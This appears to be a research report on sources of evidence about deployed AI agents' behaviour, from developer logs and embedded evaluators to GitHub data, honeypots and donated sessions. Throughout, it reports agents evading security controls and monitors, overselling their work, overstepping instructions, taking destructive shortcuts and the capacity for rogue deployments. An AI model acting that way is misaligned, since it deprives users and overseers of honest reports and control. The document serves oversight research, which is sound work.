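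Even with complete logs, somebody has to check what the classifier flags. Suppose it catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags one ordinary task in 1,000. If ten million tasks included 1,000 real cases, it would find 900 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in twelve would be genuine. A company could check those 11,000 or so records by hand or with a better model, and get a far better estimate than any outsider could produce. The logs must also cover the agents in question. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, spent three weeks with deep access to OpenAI's monitoring, mainly to estimate how much agent activity it covered and whether agents could in principle defeat it, and found several weaknesses.

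### What Anthropic learned from its own logs

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* shows what a developer can do with data that nobody else has. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) from its API, which customers use to build Claude into their own software. It also drew samples of about 500,000 from Claude Code, where it could follow whole sessions.

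Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases. Better models alone should have made it jump with each release, so Anthropic suggested that users were also learning to trust the agent with more ambitious work.

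Other measures describe how people supervise Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without their approval of each step in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action in advance to watching and stepping in, but acknowledges that it could also reflect harder tasks. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

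For the customers' agents, Anthropic had Claude score the risk and autonomy of each action from 1 to 10. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. About 80% of calls came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions in the sample, seemed irreversible. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73%, but manual checks showed that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower.

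No outsider could have produced these figures, because they include uneventful actions as well as failures. But Anthropic's oversight is limited because it cannot reliably join separate API requests into sessions. It can see that a customer's agent deleted a file and that an agent reported success, but it cannot reliably tell whether both actions belonged to the same piece of work. This gap appears serious, because OpenAI concluded from its experience with its long-running model that a sequence of steps can lead to something nobody would have approved, even when each step looks acceptable on its own.

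Privacy rules also limit what the study can check and find. Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying data to check Claude's classifications, and their system discards any group of actions that comes from too few customers. This protects those customers but removes the kind of rare behaviour that a search of ten million tasks should find. The study covers a single developer, and its API sample gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Anthropic also could not see what happened after a call left its systems, such as whether a financial trade that Claude ordered went through.

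### Why it happens and under which conditions

Developers have the strongest case for their own methods when the question is about causes. If a behaviour disappears when a developer reruns an incident many times without one instruction, that instruction probably contributed to it. In a field study, the instruction, the user and the project usually all differ from case to case, so it is harder to tell which of them contributed.

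OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also reports that monitoring a model's reasoning text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and final outputs. In one incident, the long-running model stated in its reasoning and in comments to the user that it was trying to avoid a security control. Someone who saw only its actions would have had to guess whether they were deliberate. Reasoning text can be misleading, and METR ran experiments to find out how misleading. But METR also found that the most advanced models needed to reason in ordinary language to solve hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning is likely to work for now.

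OpenAI's response to the failures shows what a developer can do with the full record. It turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that the model got worse at remembering instructions as sessions grew longer, and that training it to remember them made it follow them for longer. An outsider could hardly have reached this causal explanation. The company also built a monitor that reads the whole course of a session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

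OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. These results are encouraging but hard to weigh, because OpenAI did not publish the number of sessions, the number of incidents, or the share the monitor caught. The replay also used the kinds of failure that had prompted the safeguards, so it provides little evidence about new kinds.

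Field researchers can study causes by comparing behaviour before and after a change that somebody else introduces, such as a new model or a new default setting. Anthropic made this comparison for turn length and saw no jump at its releases. The weakness of this method is that users change over the same period. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, which may explain why the longest turns became shorter again. For most causal questions, it makes sense to find the behaviour in the field first and then reproduce it in a controlled test. OpenAI reports that when it improved a model's results on tests built from real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in actual use.

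### Effects on third parties

A developer's records of an agent mostly end where the agent's actions reach other people's systems. In one small but well-documented example, an OpenAI model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and had found a better way of adjusting the learning rate. Its user had told it to post the results only on Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions and submitted them on GitHub.

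OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but several participants had already read it, and six successive record entries cite it. One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the same contest. It found the idea in the public submission, used it and gave credit. A mistake in one company's internal evaluation had changed a public competition and the result of a test on a competitor's model. Anyone can trace these steps through the citations on GitHub, while OpenAI's own logs would have shown only the first.

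The effect here was harmless, and arguably useful to the contestants. On DseWiki, a moderator lost time. In both cases the people affected could describe the effects better than the developer could, and a field researcher can ask them. But field observation has this advantage only when outsiders can see the effects. If an agent wipes a folder on a private laptop or leaks a file within a company, there may be no public trace, and the operator is the best source.

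### Differences between developers

Customers and regulators want to know whether one company's agents misbehave more than another's. No developer can answer this from its own logs, because they cover only its own agents, and companies also differ in what they count. For example, Anthropic has reported that 0.8% of agent actions were irreversible, but OpenAI has published no comparable figure.

Field studies can compare all the developers whose agents appear on a site, but the comparison is rarely fair because people give different agents different kinds of work. A product that labels its commits will also seem to cause more problems than one whose commits pass for human work.

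An independent tester can remove most of these differences by giving all the models the same tasks and tools. Evaluation awareness can still distort the ranking, because a model that recognises tests more readily than another may rank higher for that reason alone. A ranking deserves more trust when field data on similar tasks support it. If the field data disagree, that is a reason to look for signs that a model recognised the test.

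### Outsiders with inside access

Developers have the logs but lack the independence of outsiders, so an obvious compromise is to give outsiders access. METR's assessment in early 2026 was the broadest attempt up to that point. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to confidential information such as how the companies used agents internally. It also used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and a collection of incidents, some from public reports and some that companies had disclosed to it privately.

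METR investigated whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived users or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain lasting power.

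This last finding shows the value of access. A field researcher who had seen no such case could say only that none was visible in public. METR had also asked four companies, so its negative result is stronger evidence, though it still depends on what the companies had noticed and chose to share.

Access usually comes with limits on publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and state where they depended on redacted material. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers have to take METR's judgement largely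 on trust, whereas anyone could check the DseWiki findings against the wiki.

Both companies extended such arrangements in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced "employee-like" access for a team from METR. The company argued that it cannot release everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, but that evaluators who see the evidence can report their conclusions instead. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company.

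Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing evaluators inside AI companies because outsiders used to receive only the finished model, often shortly before release. Tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. They also reveal little about a company's own controls, such as whether its monitors cover every agent.

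Three outside groups assigned to OpenAI will study several of the questions that field studies leave open. Apollo Research has six people there for four months to examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether models have attempted this in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the plan for METR, which will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training.

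Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in the most detail. From early December its staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to raw reasoning text and many transcripts from training and evaluation runs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access, and may request redactions. Transluce accepts no payment, controls its own report, and can publish which requests OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. But the lab may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

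Under a different restriction, Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that promise, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

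The ban on publishing results about internal models could have mattered in the wiki case. If the posts came from a model the company never released, an assessor working under Transluce's terms who came across the episode in a training transcript could have told the board's committee but not the public. Von Arx and colleagues did not need anyone's permission to publish.

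## Where outside researchers can find data on agents

Researchers who want to publish without a developer's permission need data that doesn't come from the developer. They can study public code contributions, decoy servers, website logs and sessions that users donate. They can also interview people who work with agents, or run agents themselves. Each source covers a different part of what agents do, and most agent use appears in none of them.

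### Code contributions on GitHub

Agents post on social sites such as Moltbook, but GitHub is a richer source because it keeps a record of each change to an open-source project, including the date, the author and every altered line. Many agents submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can discuss, accept or reject. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) covers 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, made by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) up to 1 August 2025.

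The dataset gives the title, description, agent, dates and outcome of every pull request. For 33,596 of them, from projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), it also includes the changed code, the reviewers' comments and any related bug reports. Researchers can therefore see what a maintainer objected to and whether the agent then fixed it.

The collection has grown quickly. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) describes the first release, which had 456,535 pull requests, and a fifth version runs to 31 March 2026. *Agent or Human?* (2026) used that version to find projects where agents were active, then gathered 7.8 million commits by people and agents from 1,226 of them. The paper aims to identify agents' commits that carry no signature.

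AIDev also misses agents that leave no signature. It identifies agents by their bot accounts, labels that their platforms add, and data in the commits, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). For *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), Khosravani and Mockus searched more than 180 million repositories for bot accounts, set phrases in commit messages, tags in authors' names, and configuration files containing instructions for agents. In a snapshot from October 2025, they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. A search for its bot account alone would have found 28,154, or 3.3%.

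Which agents look most active also depends on whether a researcher counts pull requests or commits. Codex made 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev's detailed subset, and Claude Code made 459. Khosravani and Mockus, however, found only 843 commits by Codex, fewer than by Claude Code. Agents that show up in pull requests also seem mostly to build new features, while those that show up in commits seem mostly to do maintenance. Khosravani and Mockus attribute this difference to how people deploy and detect the agents, so it shouldn't be taken as a difference in what the agents can do or prefer to do.

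Some agents leave almost no trace in commits. In a snapshot from December 2024, 92,276 projects had a configuration file for Copilot, but fewer than 0.5% of commits named it. A configuration file shows only that somebody prepared to use an agent, so it is weaker evidence of use than a commit that names the agent. Of the projects that had configuration files for Claude by April 2026, 63.6% also had commits that named it.

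*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that most GitHub repositories still show no trace of coding agents. Some of these repositories don't use agents, while in others developers submit an agent's work under their own names. Researchers who use AIDev also inherit its emphasis on well-known projects. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), which samples pull requests from AIDev, limits its conclusions to relatively popular open-source projects and excludes private and legacy code.

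GitHub records only what somebody chose to submit. If an agent deleted the wrong file and its user restored it before submitting, the pull request would look normal. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) followed agents' work from the first edit onwards and found that 59.4% of the code the agents wrote ended up in a commit.

### Decoy servers

People who use agents to attack computers have no reason to label them. Researchers can attract such agents with a honeypot, a decoy server deliberately left open to attack. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so almost all activity on it is worth studying. The server records each visitor's address, the commands the visitor sends and the time between them.

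Agents are hard to separate from the automated scripts that attack every exposed machine. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr, 2024), a Palisade Research project, planted text on a decoy to draw a revealing response from language models, and measured how quickly visitors responded. In about three months, the decoy logged 8,130,731 hacking attempts, of which eight, or about one in a million, came from potential AI agents. That rate describes the agents of 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest.

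Later decoys are more elaborate. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes one that adds fake files and services during an attack, depending on what the agent has done so far, and another that gives a series of fake responses, each building on the last. Both are designed to keep an agent away from real targets, and neither identifies the agent's model or scaffold. Some attacking agents can now recognise a likely decoy and skip it, so a low count of attacking agents could mean either that few are attacking or that they have become better at avoiding decoys.

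A more recent study, *OllamaDrama* (2026), used four decoys that posed as servers running Ollama, a program for hosting language models on one's own hardware. Two were in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and two were on a university network. Over 84 days from 29 June 2026, the decoys logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. These totals include visitors of every kind, so they can't be used to update Reworr's count of agents. Even a perfect count would cover only agents that look for exposed machines, which are a very small and unrepresentative part of agent use.

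### Website and network logs

An ordinary website can also record agents' visits. Its server typically logs the time of each request, the page requested, the visitor's IP address and the name reported by the visitor's software. Unlike a wiki's edit history, this log includes visitors who only read. On DseWiki, the server log provided the best evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI.

DseWiki made its logs public, but most site owners keep theirs private, partly because the logs contain human visitors' IP addresses. Owners can search their own logs, as the Wikimedia Foundation did, and find things such as unusually heavy traffic that nobody could discover by reading the site's pages.

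Companies such as Cloudflare carry traffic for a very large number of websites and can see the same visitor on many of them. Their records would be well suited to finding out how many sites the OpenAI agents had reached, which the volunteers could do only by searching for matching phrases. But these companies sell tools for managing bots, so they have a commercial interest in how large the problem looks. Outsiders mostly depend on what the companies choose to publish, except where a law gives researchers access.

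Even a complete website log leaves out the user's instructions, so researchers can't tell from it whether an agent that filled in a form did what its user wanted or something the user had forbidden. An agent that works through its user's browser can also be hard to tell apart from the user. And a single site's log ends when the agent moves to another site.

### Sessions that users donate

Unlike a server log, a session log contains the user's instructions to the agent. Baumann and colleagues built the SWE-chat dataset from the sessions of developers who had installed a logging tool made by Entire.io and agreed to publish the logs. The tool saves what the user typed, what the agent replied and every command it ran. It also links each session to the resulting commit and marks which lines the agent wrote. By September 2026, the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories,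 with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. More than 6,600 sessions include reasoning text, which outsiders can rarely read.

These logs record both what agents produce and how people work with them. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. Claude Code users interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

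Other researchers can reuse the same sessions to study safety. In Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a language model judged 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own work. The model looked for "overselling", in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than the evidence in the session supports, and "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission. A second model argued against each severe finding before it counted. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. Transluce warns against using the results to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

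The main weakness of donated sessions is self-selection. Baumann and colleagues describe their donors as early adopters, and about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. Developers who expect others to read their sessions may also be more careful than usual. Single transcripts that users post on X are even more selective. Some sessions may also be missing from the data. The average success rating was 73.2 out of 100, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would fall to 58.6 if 20% of all sessions had failed and never reached the dataset.

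SWE-chat also keeps growing, so its results change. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier release of about 6,000 sessions, in which 44% of agents' code survived into commits. The current figure is 59.4%. Researchers who use the dataset need to say which release they used, and should check who joined between releases before concluding that the agents changed.

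### Surveys, interviews and workplace fieldwork

Few companies would donate logs from their internal agents, but some will describe those agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. The survey recruited respondents through events, an online course and professional networks, and all 47 questions were optional. Only 86 of the responses concerned agents in use or on trial, and the main results come from those.

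Most of these agents had little freedom. About 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% depended mainly on people to judge their work. The interviews helped explain why. Teams gave up some capability to keep control, and some used agents internally first because errors there did less damage. One team kept an older model running because a newer one could break its agent's workflow. Reasons like these would be very hard to infer from public traces.

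The survey answers reflect how developers understand their agents, so they omit cases where an agent overstepped its instructions and nobody noticed. Company policy determined which teams could accept an interview, and most of those interviewed were in the Americas. The ten-step figure is probably out of date, since developers now build models to work unattended for much longer.

Fieldworkers can see some of what a survey respondent would miss. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) study a computational biology laboratory whose staff test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary laboratory tasks. The staff review the results and logs afterwards rather than watching the agents continuously.

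One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. Instead it used a single fly with plenty of data to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the numbers fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The project's lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team discovered the shortcut only when they examined the agent's steps.

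An automated search for errors could easily have missed this, because the output was acceptable and recognising the fault required knowing how biologists analyse such data. But reviews like this are slow. Passi and Singh mention another system in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Their evidence also comes from a team whose job is to find agents' mistakes. A laboratory that only wanted the number might have published it, so the case shows that such errors can escape notice, but not how often they do.

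### Agents that researchers run themselves

*Agents of Chaos* studied six agents in a staged deployment, and the team published the full Discord conversations. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, each on its own virtual computer. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but other researchers could contact it through Discord. The agents could install software and rewrite their own standing instructions.

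In one case, an agent trying to protect confidential information had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email program. It did not properly check whether the information was gone. The researchers also report failed attempts, including a request for help faking an email's sender, which the agent refused.

The twenty participants were told to try to break the agents, so failures were bound to be more common than in everyday use. People also started most of the agents' actions. OpenClaw prompts an agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention, but these checks and other scheduled tasks often failed. A software update during the study fixed part of the problem, yet the agents still rarely acted without explicit instructions. The study therefore provides much better evidence about how agents respond to strangers than about what they do when left alone.

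The AI Village, which leaves its agents to work for months, is better suited to that second question. Long runs can reveal problems that develop slowly, such as an agent that loses track of its goal or builds on an early mistake. They also give agents time to affect people outside the project, for instance by emailing them. But few research groups can afford many such projects. Agents that work alongside each other also influence each other, so a thousand actions from one group are much weaker evidence than a thousand from agents that have never interacted.

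### What leaves no public trace

Most work by agents happens in private repositories, company systems, email accounts and files on people's own computers. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the scale, using Microsoft's usage data for one product, GitHub Copilot. Its sample covers only one country and the first week of June 2026, but it contains 13.5 million sessions by 3.2 million users, about 750 times as many sessions as SWE-chat.

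Even with this dataset, researchers could not answer many questions about safety. To protect confidentiality, Liu and colleagues collected times, amounts of text, tool names and whether each tool worked, but no prompts, replies or code. They found that tools failed in 9% of turns, but could not tell whether the agent then reported the failure to its user.

There is even less public data on agents outside programming. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, the leading fields were technology, finance and corporate services, and 52% of the agents in use served employees of the organisation that ran them. An agent that prepares loan documents in a bank doesn't create public records such as pull requests, and the bank has good reasons not to publicise the agent's mistakes.

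Researchers who have only public data can claim little about agents in general. Suppose that 5% of agents' actions leave public traces, and that 2% of those public actions break an instruction. If no private action did so, the overall rate would be 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%. If every private action did, it would be 0.001 + 0.95, or 95.1%. Neither extreme is believable, but researchers can't narrow the range without assuming something about how private use compares with public use.

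The rate for agents in companies could be higher or lower than the rate for agents in open-source projects. Agents in companies may have tighter permissions and more supervision, but they may also have access to customer data and live systems that no open-source project has. Until somebody can compare the two groups directly, researchers should name the group they studied, such as "pull requests by labelled agents in popular open-source projects", and not extend the rate to "AI agents" in general.

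### Choosing a source: do coding agents make forbidden changes?

To find out whether coding agents make changes their users have forbidden, a researcher needs data that show the prohibition, the change, and whether the user later gave permission. Without a record of any such permission, an obedient agent could look disobedient.

| Source | Prohibition | Change | Later permission |
|---|---|---|---|
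| Agent pull requests | Seldom | Yes | Only if somebody mentions it in the discussion |
| Commits matched with a project's instruction file | Standing rules only | Yes | No |
| Decoys and website logs | No | Only on that server | No |
| Surveys and interviews | As people remember it | As people remember it | As people remember it |
| Company usage data without text | No | No | No |
| Donated sessions | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the user gave it in the session |
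| Staged deployments | Yes, but the researchers wrote it | Yes | Yes |

Outside researchers can match commits with instruction files without anyone's cooperation. Many projects keep a file of standing instructions, often called AGENTS.md, which coding agents load when they start work. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) linked 621 versions of such files to 6,541 agent commits in 268 repositories. They used language models to extract the instructions and to write a small program for each one that checked whether a commit complied. They were able to evaluate 2,053 instructions, of which agents followed 54.4% in every commit where the instruction applied and 37.3% in none.

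This sharp split should be read with caution. When one of the researchers checked 94 of the programs by hand, only 67 correctly implemented the instruction. A common fault was to treat an example in the file as a strict requirement. A faulty program can give the same verdict on every commit, so agents may have followed some of the instructions they "never" followed, without the program detecting it. Many instructions also had very few relevant commits, and 540 had just one. The split remained when Voria and colleagues looked only at instructions with at least five, so the small number of commits is a less likely explanation, but this check doesn't rule out errors from faulty programs.

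A more basic difficulty for the researcher's question is that the study groups instructions by topic, such as testing or documentation, so its rates mix prohibitions with requests to do something. A user may also have told the agent in conversation to ignore the file, in which case the commit would count as a violation even though the agent did what its user wanted.

Donated sessions include that conversation, so they are the best choice here. Tang and colleagues have already used them to study a similar question. They combined an earlier release of SWE-chat with sessions that developers had exported using another tool, SpecStory, for a total of 20,574 sessions. A language model searched for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and a second pass discarded nearly half of the candidates for lack of evidence. In 38.33% of the remaining 16,118 episodes, the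 agent broke an explicit constraint. In one, a developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent turned it into a full migration.

However, the 38.33% is a share of complaints, not the share of instructions that agents broke. The count excludes constraints that agents obeyed and violations that developers missed or quietly repaired. Tang and colleagues state that they set out to study only problems that developers made visible.

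The researcher should therefore start from the prohibitions. A language model could search SWE-chat for every instruction not to change something, such as "leave the tests alone", whether or not the user complained later. The number of these instructions is the denominator for the violation rate. The researcher would then compare each prohibition with the agent's later edits, including any that it undid before the commit, and set aside cases where the user changed their mind. People should then check a sample of the results, including cases where the model found no violation. Two experts reviewed 200 of Tang and colleagues' episodes and judged 93% genuine.

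A controlled test could then show which conditions make violations more likely. In up to 21.5% of the coding tasks in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents altered code they should have preserved. The researchers chose those tasks, so the figure cannot replace a rate from real sessions. The rate from SWE-chat would apply only to developers who publish their sessions, most of whom use Claude Code. A researcher could use public commits to help check whether similar violations occur among developers who share no logs, but would need to read the disputed cases instead of relying on automatic checks.

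## What research on social media platforms shows about access to company data

The most complete records of agents' work belong to companies, which rarely have to share them. Researchers who study social media had this problem long before language-model agents existed. They have used platforms' free tools, collected data against a platform's wishes, analysed datasets prepared by a platform and run experiments with its staff. In the EU, they also have a legal right to some of the data. Their experience is the nearest precedent for research on agents, and much of what went wrong could happen again.

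### Free access that companies withdrew

Twitter's (now X's) API let outside software retrieve public posts, and from 2021 approved academics could collect up to ten million posts a month for free. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter withdrew this free access in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle the following year. CrowdTangle showed how posts from public pages and groups spread on Facebook and Instagram, and journalists relied on it as much as academics did. In a 2023 survey, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research counted more than 100 studies of X that researchers had cancelled, suspended or moved to another platform.

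CrowdTangle had become awkward for Facebook, which owned it. A New York Times journalist used the tool to publish daily lists of the links that drew the most engagement on Facebook, and right-wing commentators often ranked highest. Facebook executives objected that the lists misrepresented what most people saw. The objection was reasonable, because a post can attract many comments without reaching many users. Still, a company that offers a tool voluntarily can close it once outsiders use it to find something embarrassing.

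Several sources of data on agents depend on the same kind of company goodwill. GitHub chose to link Copilot's commits to session logs in March 2026, and it could remove the links. A project that used the links to measure the same behaviour every year would then lose its data source partway through. Researchers can limit the loss by saving copies of the data as they collect it, where privacy rules allow, and by studying more than one company's product.

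### Data collected without permission

Researchers who don't want to depend on a company's tools can ask its users for data. In 2020 a team at New York University led by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy released a browser extension for the NYU Ad Observatory, their project on political advertising. Thousands of volunteers installed the extension, which copied the adverts Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one.

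Facebook told the team to stop that October. In August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, and the team also lost access to Facebook's official research tools. Facebook said the extension collected information about people without their consent, and cited a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The researchers answered that these people were advertisers, whose adverts were already public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it respected users' privacy. The FTC then told Facebook that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

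Projects that collect donated agent sessions work much like the extension. Users agree to share their logs, but these can contain emails and files from people who did not agree, so a developer could raise Facebook's objection with better reason than Facebook had. Developers would find it harder to cut off a tool that saves sessions on the user's computer. But a researcher who also needs an account with the developer, for instance to rerun an incident, could lose that account, as the New York team did.

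In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published reports on hate speech on the platform. X accused the group of collecting posts in breach of the platform's terms and using another organisation's login to a commercial monitoring service, and claimed tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case, finding that X wanted to punish the nonprofit for its criticism. X appealed the decision.

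The nonprofit won that stage of the dispute after almost eight months, but a smaller group might have stopped publishing when the first lawyer's letter arrived. People who study agents may have to deal with more than one such company, because collecting an agent's posts can breach the terms of the site where it wrote them, and testing the agent can breach its developer's terms. A legal protection for researchers who report flaws to a developer would not necessarily cover collecting posts.

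### Data that a company prepared

In 2018 two academics, Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, set up Social Science One to arrange for Facebook to share data with researchers on agreed terms. Its main product, released in 2020, was a very large dataset on links shared on Facebook. It included counts of how many users in various groups had seen or clicked each link, with random noise added to protect individuals' privacy.

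In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the U.S. data it had given researchers covered only about half of its users in the country. It had told researchers that the data included everyone, but it had left out people whose political leanings it could not determine. These people presumably engaged less with politics than other users did, so studies of political news that used the data had probably overestimated the typical user's interest in such news. Some researchers had spent more than a year on their analyses.

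Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, discovered the error when he compared the dataset with a report that Facebook had just begun to publish on its most widely viewed posts and found that the figures did not match. Such an error can occur without bad faith, and people outside the company could not have detected it from the dataset alone.

A similar mistake in agent data could hide much of the behaviour that safety researchers want to measure. Suppose a developer accidentally leaves the 5% of sessions that crashed out of a sample. If agents broke an instruction in 1% of ordinary sessions and 20% of crashed ones, the true rate would be 1.95% (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%), but the dataset would show 1%. Researchers can allow for an omission only if they know about it, as with Anthropic's disclosed rule of discarding groups of actions that come from too few customers.

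### Experiments run jointly with Meta

For the 2020 US presidential election, Meta (then called Facebook) let outside academics design experiments on its platforms with its own researchers. The company did not pay the academics, who had the final say over what the papers concluded. The teams registered their plans in advance. They could change what consenting users saw in their feeds for three months, which no outsider could do alone.

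Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent rapporteur. In *Science* in 2023, he judged the work rigorous and trustworthy but advised against using the project as a model. He said the researchers had "independence by permission". Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the academics depended on them to learn what data existed and therefore which questions they could ask. Evaluators who now work inside AI companies on agreed terms also have independence by permission.

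One of the experiments, which replaced the usual feed with posts in chronological order, later led to a dispute. The first results, in 2023, showed that the change had no detectable effect on political polarisation, and that people saw more material from untrustworthy sources than those who kept Meta's algorithm. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had made dozens of emergency changes to its algorithm around the election. They estimated that these changes had cut the share of misinformation in users' feeds by about a quarter. The comparison group had therefore used a version of the algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual, so the experiment could not show how the chronological feed compared with the ordinary version. Meta stood by the research and replied that it had publicly disclosed the measures at the time.

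Both sides can be right. A public announcement that a company has taken temporary measures doesn't give readers of the paper the dates and size of each change, which they need to interpret the result. Developers can change an agent's model, standing instructions or monitoring at any point during a study, often without the user noticing. Anyone who agrees to a joint study of agents should therefore ask for a dated list of such changes and publish it with the results.

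### The right to data under Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give researchers data for the study of "systemic risks", so this access no longer depends on the companies' permission. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the European Commission designates services that about 10% of the EU population, or around 45 million people, visit each month, and enforces the strictest rules against them itself. The systemic risks listed in the law include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, health and children. Researchers may also study whether a company's measures against these risks work.

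Article 40 treats public and non-public data differently, as European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain.

| | Public data (paragraph 12) | Non-public data (paragraph 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Posts and comments that anyone can read | Who saw which posts, results of tests of new features |
| Who may apply | Researchers independent of commercial interests, including those at nonprofits | Researchers who also belong to a research organisation |
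| Conditions | Disclose funding, protect the data, ask only for what the study needs | The same, and publish the results free of charge |
| Where to apply | The company | A national regulator |

Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since 29 October 2025. They may apply to the regulator in their own country, but the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides. That regulator checks the applicant's affiliation, funding and plans for protecting the data, and has 80 working days either to send the company a formal request or to explain why it will not. It can take longer if it gives reasons. The company may then ask for changes to the request, and it and the regulator may try mediation, but the regulator makes the final decision.

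The detailed rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025). Two of them address problems from the earlier episodes. A company may not automatically refuse data for commercial reasons, though such reasons can justify stricter conditions, such as requiring researchers to work in a secure computing environment from which they cannot remove the data. The regulation also treats an approved request as a legal obligation under EU privacy law, so a company in Facebook's position would find it much harder to argue that privacy rules forbade it to cooperate.

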